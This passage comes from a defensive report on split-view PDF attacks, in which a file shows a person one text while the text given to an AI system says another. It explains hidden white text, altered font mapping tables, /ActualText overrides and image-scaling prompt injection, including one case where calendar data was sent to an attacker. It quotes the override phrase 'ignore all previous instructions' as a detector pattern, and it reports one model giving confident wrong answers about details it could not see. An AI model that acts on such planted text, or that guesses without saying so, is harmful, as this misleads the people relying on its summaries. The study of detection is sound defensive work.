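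The customer could ask for a clause stating that the visible page prevails and that the supplier guarantees the extracted text matches it. This might let the customer recover losses without proving that the supplier created the mismatch deliberately. The customer would still have to show that the mismatch came from the file and not from an AI mistake.

The company could store the PDF, the text the model received, the answer and the manager's approval together, and sign the whole record. This would solve the archive problem and make it easier to trace the error to the supplier, but the wrong date would still enter the calendar unless someone compared the text with the page.

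Only a consistency check can find the mismatch before the company acts on it. For invoices, software can compare labelled amounts, and the German tolerance for rounding and shortened descriptions shows one way to separate harmless differences from important ones. A contract has no standard list of fields, so the company would have to decide that a changed notice period matters and a missing page number doesn't. It would also have to decide what to do with a file that fails the check. Rejecting it automatically would penalize a supplier whose scanner is bad, while accepting it with a warning would leave the decision to the same busy manager.

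German VAT rules also suggest checking a document against separate records. A business can support an invoice's authenticity by matching it with the order, contract, delivery note or payment. If the structured data gave the amount due as €10,000 for an order worth €1,000, this check would reveal the problem without anyone comparing the data with the page. In the contract example, the company could compare the 30 days reported by the assistant with the email in which the parties had agreed on 90. A judge reading a new argument or a recruiter reading a stranger's résumé will often have no such record.

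## How can a mismatch be detected?

If a judge or recruiter has no separate record to check a document against, they have to find the mismatch in the file itself. Software can help by comparing the visible page with the extracted text, inspecting the file's structure, or searching the extracted text for suspicious wording.

### Comparing the page with the text

The most direct method is to obtain both versions and compare them. For the supplier's contract, a program would:

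1. extract the text, ideally with the same extractor that the AI service uses;
2. draw each page as an image;
3. run OCR on the images to get the words a person would see;
4. align the two texts, so that each word is next to its counterpart;
5. examine whatever doesn't match.

The leftovers give a clue to the cause:

| What is left over | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The text has "30" where the page has "90" | Semantic override, or an OCR error |
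| The text has a sentence that the page lacks | Hidden text |
| Both have the same words in a different order | Reading order |
| The text has nonsense where the page has words | Font decoding |
| The page has words that the text lacks | An omission, or words inside a picture such as a logo |

OCR makes mistakes, so the comparison will show some differences even when the file has not been manipulated. If the contract has 25,000 characters and OCR reads 99.9 per cent of them correctly, there will be about 25 false differences, most of them one character long. The change from 90 to 30 is also one character long. A program that ignores small differences will miss it, and one that reports them all will list it among the OCR errors, where a reviewer may overlook it. The program should therefore check numbers, dates and names more strictly than other words, perhaps by running OCR on them again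 at a higher resolution.

OCR can also read text that people can't see. Murray found that Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, could read very slightly off-white letters on a white page. His tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, so that OCR misses the letters too.

Wermelinger describes a method that avoids OCR by looking for content that makes no difference to the drawn page. It catches a white sentence, because the page looks the same without it. It misses the altered notice period, because the 90 is visible on the page even though an extractor returns 30. He rates this method as slow and OCR as very slow, while a program that checks for known hiding techniques is fast and needs few resources. These ratings come from an engineer's slide, not from measurements.

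### PhantomLint

PhantomLint, a tool for PDFs and web pages that Murray released in 2025, saves work by running OCR only on passages that might be commands to an AI system. It splits the extracted text into blocks of roughly a paragraph, and a small language model compares every stretch of each block with ten typical phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "this candidate is well qualified". If a stretch resembles one of these phrases, PhantomLint renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block, runs OCR on it, and lists the words that are in the extracted text but not in the image. It raises an alarm only if those words overlap with the suspicious stretch.

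This second condition prevents many false alarms. Murray's paper quotes several prompts in full view, so a tool that checked only the wording would flag it. Limiting OCR to a small area also matters. If someone hid a command on a page that also quoted it visibly, OCR of the whole page would find the words, and the hidden copy would pass.

Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Result |
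|---|---|---|
| Test files he made | 26 | Detected the hidden prompt in all of them |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | Detected the hidden prompt in all of them |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | No alarms |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025 | 3,257 | Three alarms, all false |

The 113 real documents were mostly CVs and preprints. Most contained hidden instructions to give a favourable verdict, though one CV contained an instruction to write a story about Shrek and Donkey.

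PhantomLint's perfect score on these documents is good evidence that it finds familiar commands in real files, but not that it would recognise a command in unfamiliar words. Murray started with preprints that Lin had already identified and found the rest by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list. Flagging part of the hidden prompt was also enough to count as a detection.

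PhantomLint raised three false alarms among the ICML papers, a rate of about 0.09 per cent. Two came from OCR errors near letters outside the English alphabet, and the third came from text that the authors had deliberately made very small. Murray chose these papers because the conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. The test doesn't show whether the authors had removed the prompts from the public copies or the tool missed them.

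PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about two and a half days for the whole set. The other real documents averaged 44 seconds, since many were one- or two-page CVs.

The tool would not catch the false notice period. "30 days" doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so the tool would never run OCR on that clause. Even if it did, it would miss the mismatch because it ignores numbers when identifying hidden words. It would also miss a change in reading order, because every word in the text would still appear in the image.

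### Inspecting the structure of the file

Liu and Ming's scanner checks a PDF's drawing instructions and font information without drawing the page. It applies rules to look for structures that can make the two versions differ, such as unpainted text, replacement text, switched-off layers and fonts with missing information. The rules don't depend on what the text means, so the scanner can find an invisible line giving 30 days as easily as an invisible command.

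On academic papers, the scanner took under 0.3 seconds per file, while rendering the pages and running OCR took over 20 seconds on the same computer. At those rates, 10,000 papers would take under 50 minutes with the scanner and more than two days with OCR.

The scanner's rules flagged all 25 extraction gaps, but Liu and Ming had written each rule for the gap it was tested on. They also tested the scanner on seven samples from an open-source toolkit for making PDFs with hidden prompts, and it flagged five. The two it missed used document metadata and zero-width characters, which Liu and Ming's catalogue doesn't cover. The toolkit's own scanner flagged six of the 25 gaps, all of them hidden text.

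A structural rule can show that the extracted text might differ from the page, but not whether the difference matters. For example, a font with a missing table may still produce correct text in the customer's extractor.

### False alarms and base rates

To see how often the rules flag ordinary files, Liu and Ming ran the scanner on 4,722 papers from security and AI conferences and 5,000 PDFs from the web. They called a finding "high-confidence" if the file's structure directly changed the extracted text or closely matched a known gap. The label doesn't imply that anyone meant to deceive.

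Their rates correspond to these numbers of flagged files in every 10,000:

| Family | Papers, any finding | Papers, high-confidence | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 2 | 2 | 46 | 46 |
| Hidden text | 11 | 4 | 48 | 28 |
| Reading order | 308 | 0 | 153 | 0 |
| Font decoding | 681 | 681 | 24 | 24 |

Most of the 681 papers flagged for font decoding were flagged because of LaTeX, the typesetting software many scientists use, whose fonts often lack a reliable /ToUnicode table. The scanner is correct about the problem with the table, but the authors have done nothing wrong. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these findings at random and found all of them harmless, though a sample of that size can't rule out that a few per cent of the others are harmful.

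Now suppose a conference receives 10,000 harmless papers and ten with hidden commands, and the scanner catches all ten. The ten are invented, while the false alarms follow from the table:

| Rules the conference acts on | Dishonest papers flagged | Harmless papers flagged | Share of flagged papers that are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-confidence rules | 10 | Up to 687 | About 1.4% |
| Hidden text and semantic override only | 10 | Up to 6 | About 63% |

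When very few files are dishonest, even a rule that flags only a small share of honest ones can produce far more false alarms than correct ones (the base-rate problem). If the conference automatically rejected every paper with a high-confidence finding, it would turn away about 1 in 15 honest authors, nearly all because of their fonts. Leaving out the font rule would remove almost all the false alarms with little loss of detection, since font-decoding gaps are a poor way to plant a chosen claim.

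The low false-alarm rates for the other two families are uncertain. In a set of 4,722 papers, rates of 4 and 2 in 10,000 mean about two papers and one paper, so the true rates could easily be several times higher. Liu and Ming treat the whole set as harmless, but they describe inspecting only the font findings. Much of the set comes from AI conferences in 2024 and 2025, when some authors were hiding prompts, so one or two of these "false alarms" might be real.

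The web figures are probably more relevant to a company that receives contracts. Semantic override is the most common high-confidence finding in those figures, perhaps because some of the files use /ActualText as intended, to help blind readers. If so, rejecting flagged files automatically could penalise suppliers for making their documents accessible.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference similarly noted that the scanner's rules can't be adjusted to trade off missed attacks against false alarms, and that a flagged file may be safe to give to a model.

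Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner for triage, to select files for a proper comparison of page and text. At their rates, it would report findings in at most about 1,000 of 10,000 papers. Scanning all 10,000 and running OCR on only those 1,000 would take between six and seven hours instead of more than two days. But nobody would compare page and text in the other 9,000, so any mismatch the scanner's rules don't cover would go undetected.

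### Classifying the extracted text

A text classifier here labels text as "suspicious" or "normal". *CrackedPDFs* notes that most defences against prompt injection work on text after extraction. By then, extraction has usually reduced the PDF to a plain string of characters, without the colours, positions, fonts and layers that would show which words were hidden.

A classifier might well flag the line that Galileu caught in the Parauapebas petition, because a command to an artificial intelligence is out of place in a lawsuit. But it can't distinguish a hidden command from one quoted openly in a paper about hidden commands. It also can't detect a false hidden claim such as "the customer must give 30 days' notice", because only the visible page shows that the claim is false.

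*CrackedPDFs* compares several kinds of detector on 29,322 files generated from 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these files, 9,774 contain hidden instructions and 19,548 are harmless. The harmless files include matched controls, which are variants of the same documents used for the files with hidden instructions. Without these controls, a detector could score well just by recognising traces of the software that made the files. The study used all versions of a document either to train the detectors or to test them, never both.

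The best detector was a hybrid that uses the extracted text together with features of the file, such as how much of its text is white, tiny or off the page. On 2,919 files held back for testing, its results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Files with hidden instructions | 971 | 2 |
| Harmless files | 78 | 1,868 |

Recall is the share of bad files that a detector finds, here 971 out of 973, or 99.8 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are bad, here 971 out of 1,049, or 92.6 per cent. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are:

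F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.960

This score depends heavily on the share of files that contain hidden instructions. In the test it was a third, a far higher share than any conference or employer is likely to receive. The hybrid flagged 4 per cent of the harmless files. At that rate, it would raise about 400 false alarms among the 10,000 harmless papers in the earlier example. With only ten dishonest papers to find, the same detector's precision would fall to about 2 per cent and its F1 to about 0.05.

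The other detectors scored:

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Word-based model, text only | 1.000 |
| XGBoost, file structure only | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression, file structure only | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, text only | 0.390 |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did hardly better on this test than a detector that flagged every file, which would get an F1 of 0.5. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for recognising prompt injections, had a recall of 0.252, so it missed about three quarters of the hidden instructions even though it received the extracted text.

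The word-based model's perfect score is misleading. The software that made the test files had put a fixed marker around every hidden instruction so that the researchers could check it was there. An audit found these markers and other artificial phrases among the words the model relied on most. Real attackers would have no reason to include them, so the model had learned to recognise the benchmark rather than the attack. The researchers removed the markers from the hybrid's text and confirmed that the hybrid did not rely on them. They also retrained the hybrid with the labels shuffled at random, and its F1 fell to 0.500, as expected if the original labels contained a real signal.

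The hybrid detector did well on several, but not all, of the kinds of attack that the researchers had held out of its training. One kind hides an instruction in an acrostic, where selected letters of the text spell out a message. The detector scored these files higher than their harmless controls in only 42 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. With another kind, which uses extremely small characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 against the full set of harmless files. The F1 result matters more in practice, because a company that receives a suspicious contract has no harmless version to compare it with.

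The benchmark's hidden text is all instructions, so the results don't show how well the hybrid would find a false notice period. The files are also artificial and one page long, and *CrackedPDFs* makes no claim about real documents or attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Filters in extraction tools

Some extractors can remove hidden text before it reaches a model. OpenDataLoader, an open-source extractor, has filters for hidden text, tiny text, text off the page and switched-off layers. The filters are on by default.

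When Liu and Ming tested this tool, it removed the tiny text, the text flattened to zero height and the switched-off layer. It left in the other eight kinds of hidden text, including white text and off-page text, even though it is advertised as filtering off-page text. The version they tested may differ from the current one.

Other tools let the developer choose whether to skip hidden text. Bit Miracle's *Property SkipInvisibleText*, a documentation page for a PDF library, describes a setting, off by default, that skips unpainted text, text outside the permitted drawing region and text on hidden layers. According to the page, the setting doesn't cover white text on a white background or text underneath an image, so it would have missed the hidden commands in the Brazilian petitions. LlamaIndex's *Ignore Options* describes an optional LlamaParse setting that does cover white text on a white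 background.

Default settings matter because many developers never change them. In June 2026, OneOffTech ran one PDF containing seven kinds of invisible or deceptive text through 13 configurations of extraction tools, using their default handling of such text. Twelve of the 13 extracted text that matched the background colour, and only one, LLMWhisperer, left out all seven kinds. The test suggests that developers shouldn't assume an extractor filters out any such text, though a single file isn't enough to rank the tools.

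Filtering out hidden text would not affect the altered mapping table. A strict filter that removed all unpainted text would also delete a scanned contract's OCR layer, and the assistant could receive an empty document.

If a filter silently deletes a hidden sentence and the assistant then summarises the contract correctly, nobody learns that the supplier tried to mislead the assistant. A filter that records what it removes would protect the assistant and also give the manager a reason to look at the file.

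### What a reviewer can check by hand

A reviewer without special software can copy all the text in the PDF into a plain text editor. The editor ignores colour and size, so white or tiny words appear in ordinary type. The reviewer then has to compare the pasted text with the page, starting with the clauses that matter most, because skimming for anything strange would miss an ordinary phrase such as "30 days".

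What the pasted text contains depends on the PDF program. Liu and Ming tested text extraction in ten programs that also display pages. Copying by hand may not give identical results, but their figures are a reasonable guide:

| Difference | Programs that revealed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Tiny, fully transparent or horizontally squeezed text | 10 |
| White text on white | 9 |
| Altered mapping table | 7 |
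| Text on a switched-off layer | 6 |
| Replacement text in /ActualText | 5 |
| Text off the page | 3 |
| Wrong reading order | 3 to 6, depending on the file |
| Missing font information | 2 to 9, depending on the file |

The copy-and-paste check works best for hidden text, except text placed off the page or on hidden layers. It is less reliable for semantic overrides, and in half the programs it would miss a notice period changed through /ActualText. Reading-order gaps are the easiest to overlook because, even when the program reveals one, the pasted text contains all the right words, only in a different order. The check can also miss font-decoding gaps, because the reviewer's program may decode the characters correctly where the AI service's extractor gets them wrong.

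Chrome's PDF engine revealed more than twice as many gaps as Adobe Acrobat, so a reviewer who normally uses Acrobat should also try copying the text from Chrome. A program that returns cleaner text is a safer source for an AI system, but it is less useful for this check because it reveals fewer gaps.

A clean result shows only that one program's text matches the page. The reviewer can check what the assistant received by asking it to quote the notice clause word for word and comparing the quotation with the page. In the contract example, the assistant would most likely quote "30 days" where the page shows 90. Models sometimes misquote, so a mismatch is a reason to examine the file, not proof that someone altered it.

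## Can the machine be made to read what the person reads?

A company can give the model a picture of each page in place of the text stored in the file, rather than search every file for a mismatch. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against split-view text, as long as the service does it consistently. It keeps most hidden text from the model, but the model can still miss or misread something that a person sees clearly in the picture.

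### Reading the drawn page

In image-based reading, the ingestion stack draws each page as a PDF viewer would and passes only the picture to an OCR program or to a model that accepts images. The picture of the supplier's contract shows "90 days". The stack does not use the altered mapping table to draw the 9, so the 30 never reaches the assistant. Invisible sentences do not appear in the picture, so they do not reach the assistant either.

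A picture can also preserve content that extraction loses or changes. A picture of LayerX's web page would have included the dangerous instructions that eleven assistants missed, and a picture of a budget displayed in thousands would show the assistant the same $1,000 that the manager sees. Reading order should improve too, because the model can see a table's columns and lines, although it still has to work out which way to read them.

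The protection disappears if the product sends the extracted text along with the page image. Buyers can't tell from a tool's name whether they are protected. Docling and Unstructured can both work from page images, but Liu and Ming tested them in their text modes, where both were exposed to most of the gaps.

### When a longer file changes the method

The best evidence for image-based reading comes from Gemini 3's web chat, which behaved as if it read pictures of the pages. Liu and Ming lengthened their test files with harmless filler pages and kept the misleading page at the end:

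| Length of file | Semantic override | Hidden text | Reading order | Font decoding | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 40 or 80 pages | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 pages | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

Gemini gave the user no sign that anything had changed. Liu and Ming infer from the answers that it had switched to extracted text. They suggest the reason is the work of rendering pages as images and processing them, which grows with every page. They tested no lengths between 80 and 120 pages, so the switch could happen anywhere in that range.

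With a 120-page file, the web chat was exposed to more gaps than Gemini's API had been with one-page files. A company that tested the web chat on a short contract would therefore be wrongly reassured about its long ones. A dishonest supplier could also exploit the switch by attaching a few dozen pages of standard terms.

Splitting long files before uploading them might help, but nobody seems to have tested this, and Google could change the threshold at any time. A more reliable precaution is to regularly upload a test file as long as the company's longest contracts, with a harmless split-view page at the end, and check the service's output.

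Some vendors say they already read documents this way. Thomson Reuters says in *When a filing says one thing to the judge* that CoCounsel, its AI assistant for lawyers, runs OCR on imported Word and PDF files, so white or extremely small text never reaches the AI. If this is accurate, it should also stop the altered mapping table, but the company gives no test results and says nothing about long files. It also says OCR captures only text that the human eye can see, but Murray found that a common OCR program could read slightly off-white letters on a white page.

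### Detail that a picture loses

AI services often shrink large images before a model receives them. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured the effect by testing how well seven recent models could read random five-character codes. They printed the codes in black on a white label, at ten text sizes, on images of four sizes.

On an image 1,024 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes when the capital letters were 4.2 pixels tall. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, which Claude shrinks to less than a third of its width, the letters had to be 12 pixels tall for the same accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash needed letters 4.2 and 13.2 pixels tall. The two OpenAI models kept images at full size by default, but the service rejected the largest ones.

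An ordinary contract page should remain legible after Claude shrinks it. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 3,500 pixels tall, and Claude's limits would reduce it to about 2,300. The capitals in an eight-point footnote would still be about 15 pixels tall, well above what Sonnet needed to read text. A building plan on A0 paper is four times as tall and wide. If Claude shrank the plan to the same size, the same footnote's capitals would be just under 4 pixels tall, close to the limit of what Sonnet could read. A person can zoom in on the plan to read the footnote.

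Software can zoom in for the model too. Vohra and Xu asked Claude and Gemini models 601 questions about small details in large photographs. Cutting each photo into up to nine overlapping tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points. They also tried a two-step method, in which the model first identifies the relevant region and then receives a crop of it from the original. This was at least as accurate as tiling on Gemini and within 2.5 percentage points of it on Claude, and it used about 40 per cent as many image tokens (the units AI companies use to measure and charge for input).

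Claude uses up to 4,784 tokens for one image, so a 120-page contract could take about 574,000 tokens if the service treated every page as a full-size image, not counting any zooming. This makes Liu and Ming's explanation for the 120-page result plausible.

The models also differed in how they handled questions about details that were no longer visible to them. About half the time, the Claude and Gemini models answered that they couldn't tell. But Gemini gave a confident wrong answer to 43 to 48 per cent of these questions, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for Claude. To a manager reading a summary, a confident guess about the notice period would look the same as a hidden claim.

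OCR programs and models can also misread large, clear text. The OpenAI models got some of the larger codes wrong even at full size. A random code is a fair stand-in for an account number, since neither has context that would reveal a wrong character. A supplier can't easily control these mistakes, so they are less useful for fraud than an altered mapping table, but they can still put a wrong date in the calendar.

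### Text that people can read and models miss

Vohra and Xu used black text on a white background, so their test doesn't show how well models read faint text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, collected 1,700 images containing text that is difficult for software. They kept an image only if at least two of three people agreed on what it said. The study concerns content moderation, where someone wants people to read a harmful message and an automated moderator to miss it. The models extracted the text from only a small share of the images:

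| What makes the text difficult | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Very small letters | 18% | 40% |
| Something partly covers the letters | 10% | 23% |
| Letters close to the background colour | 4% | 6% |
| Messy or cursive handwriting | 16% | 44% |
| A landscape or other scene forms the letters | Under 1% | 2% |

Many of the images came from online communities that try to evade moderation, so the rates for ordinary documents should be much better. Both models also date from 2025. But a supplier could print a contract's renewal clause in light grey, which a patient reader could make out and the assistant would miss. This would be a failure of completeness that image-based reading would not prevent, and the supplier could correctly say that the clause was on the page.

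Newer models still miss some text that people can read. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on a typeface called Decoy Font. It puts two texts in the same place, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading:

| Reader and image size | Outlined text read correctly | Shaded text read correctly |
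|---|---|---|
| Ten people, 512 pixels | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Six models, 512 pixels | 80% to 99.7% | 0% to 1% |
| Ten people, 64 pixels | 0% | 98.7% |
| Six models, 64 pixels | 0% | 94% to 100% |

The models scored no higher than 1 per cent on the shaded text even when the prompt explained exactly where to look for it. They read it easily once shrinking the picture had removed the outlines, so they can recognise the letters, but the outlines seem to interfere. Decoy Font would be a poor way to deceive an attentive manager, who would see two overlapping texts. Still, the experiment shows that a person and a model can read different words in the same picture.

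Eric Lu, who designed Decoy Font, released another typeface called Ghost Font in July 2026. Its letters are made of moving dots, and people can read them while the animation plays. NDTV reports that Lu tried it on Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the models struggled until he told them how it worked. This was the designer's own demonstration, and it gave no success rates. Ghost Font also has little bearing on contracts, because a printed page or a paused animation shows only random dots.

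As models improve, a picture of the page may no longer keep out writing too faint for the reviewer to see. *Hawkeye* (2026) introduces a model trained to read text in images near the limit of human eyesight. A model that sees better than the reviewer could read the faint writing from the picture.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Shrinking an image can add readable text as well as remove it. The software calculates each pixel of the smaller image from several pixels of the original, so a pattern that looks like slight noise at full size can turn into letters. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed this on Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant and several other products. In one demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Google's command-line tool for Gemini, and the text that appeared after shrinking made the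 tool send the user's calendar data to an attacker.

That attack also needed a setting that approved every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits, a security company, had to work out how each product shrank images and design pictures to suit. It doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded. Hiding the text was even easier on Vertex AI Studio, a Google service for developers, because the screen displayed the original picture, not the smaller one the model received.

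A follow-up on newer models suggests that the effect depends heavily on how much the image shrinks. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made 300 pictures, each 512 pixels wide, and tested them on four models. An attack succeeded if the model missed the planted text at full size but found it in the smaller version:

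| Width of the smaller image | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 59% |
| 128 pixels | 18% |
| 224 pixels | 7% |
| 336 pixels | 6% |

Current services rarely shrink anything that much. Claude, for example, reduces a 12-megapixel photo to about 2,200 pixels wide. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages used by AI agents, the agents acted on the planted text only about 4 per cent of the time. These results don't rule out the attacks that Trail of Bits demonstrated, because its pictures, unlike those of Zhao and colleagues, exploited the details of each product's shrinking method.

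The test also has a weakness, because it treats text as hidden if a model fails to report it, even if people can see it easily. Zhao and colleagues used image-generation software to blend text into textured scenes, and they acknowledge that they didn't establish whether people could see it. Li and colleagues used a related technique for the scenes that people could read but GPT-5 almost never could.

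### Whose view counts?

Having a model read images of pages assumes that every viewer shows the same page. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, show that a single image file can look different on standard and high-dynamic-range screens, and that current models read only the standard version. PDF viewers can also display the same file differently, so Liu and Ming checked their files in ten of them. A company is unlikely to do that for every contract, but it could convert each page to an image once, with one program, and give that image to both the manager and the assistant.

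"Flattening" incoming files into pictures wouldn't work for a blind manager who uses a screen reader, because screen readers need text. Many people also enlarge the text, change its colours or have it read aloud. Flattening removes the false 30, but also the correct text, the headings, the table structure and any descriptions of charts. Running OCR on the pictures would restore most of the words, with some errors, but probably not the author's descriptions.

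If the company gave pictures to the assistant and kept the original file for people, the assistant would report 90 days, but the blind manager would hear 30. She would now be the one receiving the false version, and if she corrected the assistant's answer to match what she heard, she would put the wrong date in the calendar.

A better aim is to keep the text and make sure it matches the page. The PDF Association's accessibility tests already fail a file if its mapping table gives the wrong character for a visible one. Enforcing that rule on incoming contracts would help blind readers and AI systems. The check would have to allow for text with no printed equivalent, such as a description of a chart.

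### What organisations can require

Companies and courts can also change their procedures. The following measures would do different things about the supplier's contract:

| Measure | Effect on the contract | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Show the reviewer the extracted text | The manager can see the 30 | She still has to compare it with the page |
| Store the extracted text with the decision | An investigator can trace the 30 | The wrong date still enters the calendar |
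| Require evidence located on the page | A picture of the clause shows 90 next to the answer | Omitted clauses stay hidden |
| Accept only restricted formats | The supplier types one notice period into a form | The form and the signed contract may disagree |
| Block unexplained differences | The service stops before it uses the 30 | Someone must decide which differences are acceptable |
| Require paper | The printed contract contains only the 90 | Scanning takes work and can introduce errors |

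Trail of Bits recommends that services always show users a preview of what the model receives, including in developer tools. The preview has to show the file after all processing. If it shows the original file, as Vertex AI Studio did, it will reassure users without showing them what the model received. A 120-page preview would be too long for most people to check, so showing only the passages behind each answer would be more useful.

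The service should show those passages as pictures cut from the drawn page, because a quotation from the extracted text would only repeat the 30. The manager would then see 90 next to the assistant's 30, or an empty space where the assistant had read an invisible sentence. Vohra and Xu's two-step method suggests that current models can often identify the right region of an image, though nobody seems to have tested this as a check on split-view documents. The pictures wouldn't reveal a clause that the assistant had left out, because there would be no answer to illustrate.

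Restricted formats leave less room for a second version. A web form where the supplier enters the notice period stores a single value, which the manager and the software both read. Trail of Bits advises services to limit the size of uploaded images rather than shrink them. Plain text files have no fonts or layers, but they can contain invisible characters. Restrictions also exclude people who can't supply the required format, which is a bigger problem for a court than for a company choosing among suppliers.

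Trail of Bits considers it an even stronger defence to limit what the AI system can do. Text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. Requiring confirmation would have interrupted the theft of the calendar data. It would do much less against a hidden claim, since the manager would confirm a calendar entry she believed was correct.

Official guidance on hidden content can help prevent accidents. The US National Security Agency's advice on redaction, for example, is for people who want to remove secrets from a file before they release it. An honest supplier who follows such advice will send fewer files with leftover text. But a company that receives contracts can't rely on this guidance, because a dishonest supplier has no reason to clean the file.

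### Blocking unexplained differences

Liu and Ming's long-term proposal is dual-view consistency, in which the service would compare what the page shows with what the model is about to receive, decide which differences are legitimate, and block the rest. They haven't built or tested such a system. They favour it over repairing extractors one at a time because a new extractor could follow the PDF standard and still bring back the same problem.

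Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to allow:

| Difference between page and text | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| One joined shape on the page, the letters "ffi" in the text | Allow |
| A chart on the page, a description of it in the text | Allow, but label the description as text the page doesn't show |
| "90 days" on the page, "30 days" in the text | Stop and ask |

A supplier could put a false figure in the chart description, so the service would leave a gap in its defence if it didn't check descriptions. If it labelled the description, the assistant could use it and tell the manager that the figure came from text she can't see.

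The service doesn't need to know whether the notice period of 30 came from a scanner or the supplier. The company can hold the contract and ask the supplier to confirm the figure, which keeps a wrong date out of the calendar without accusing anyone. To avoid holding contracts over every OCR error, the service could hold one only when the two versions differ on a fact that affects the decision.

The nearest tested example is a detector for images, built by Zhao and colleagues, that compares what a model reads in the same picture at several sizes. It cut the success rate of their attack from 61 to 24 per cent. When they adapted the attack once to evade it, the detector still cut the success rate from 43 to 15 per cent and rejected none of the matching harmless pictures. These results are encouraging for the idea, but a detector that lets through 15 to 24 per cent of attacks would not be enough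 on its own for contracts or court filings. Pictures of textured scenes also have few of the legitimate differences that make documents hard to compare.

Requiring paper filings, as the Connecticut court did with Elliott, avoids the comparison altogether and would also defeat an altered mapping table. But the court's staff have to receive and scan the documents, and a blind lawyer on the other side has to wait for OCR and accept its mistakes. Those burdens are reasonable for one person who has abused electronic filing, but a company with thousands of suppliers would give up most of the benefits of electronic documents to stop a few dishonest suppliers.
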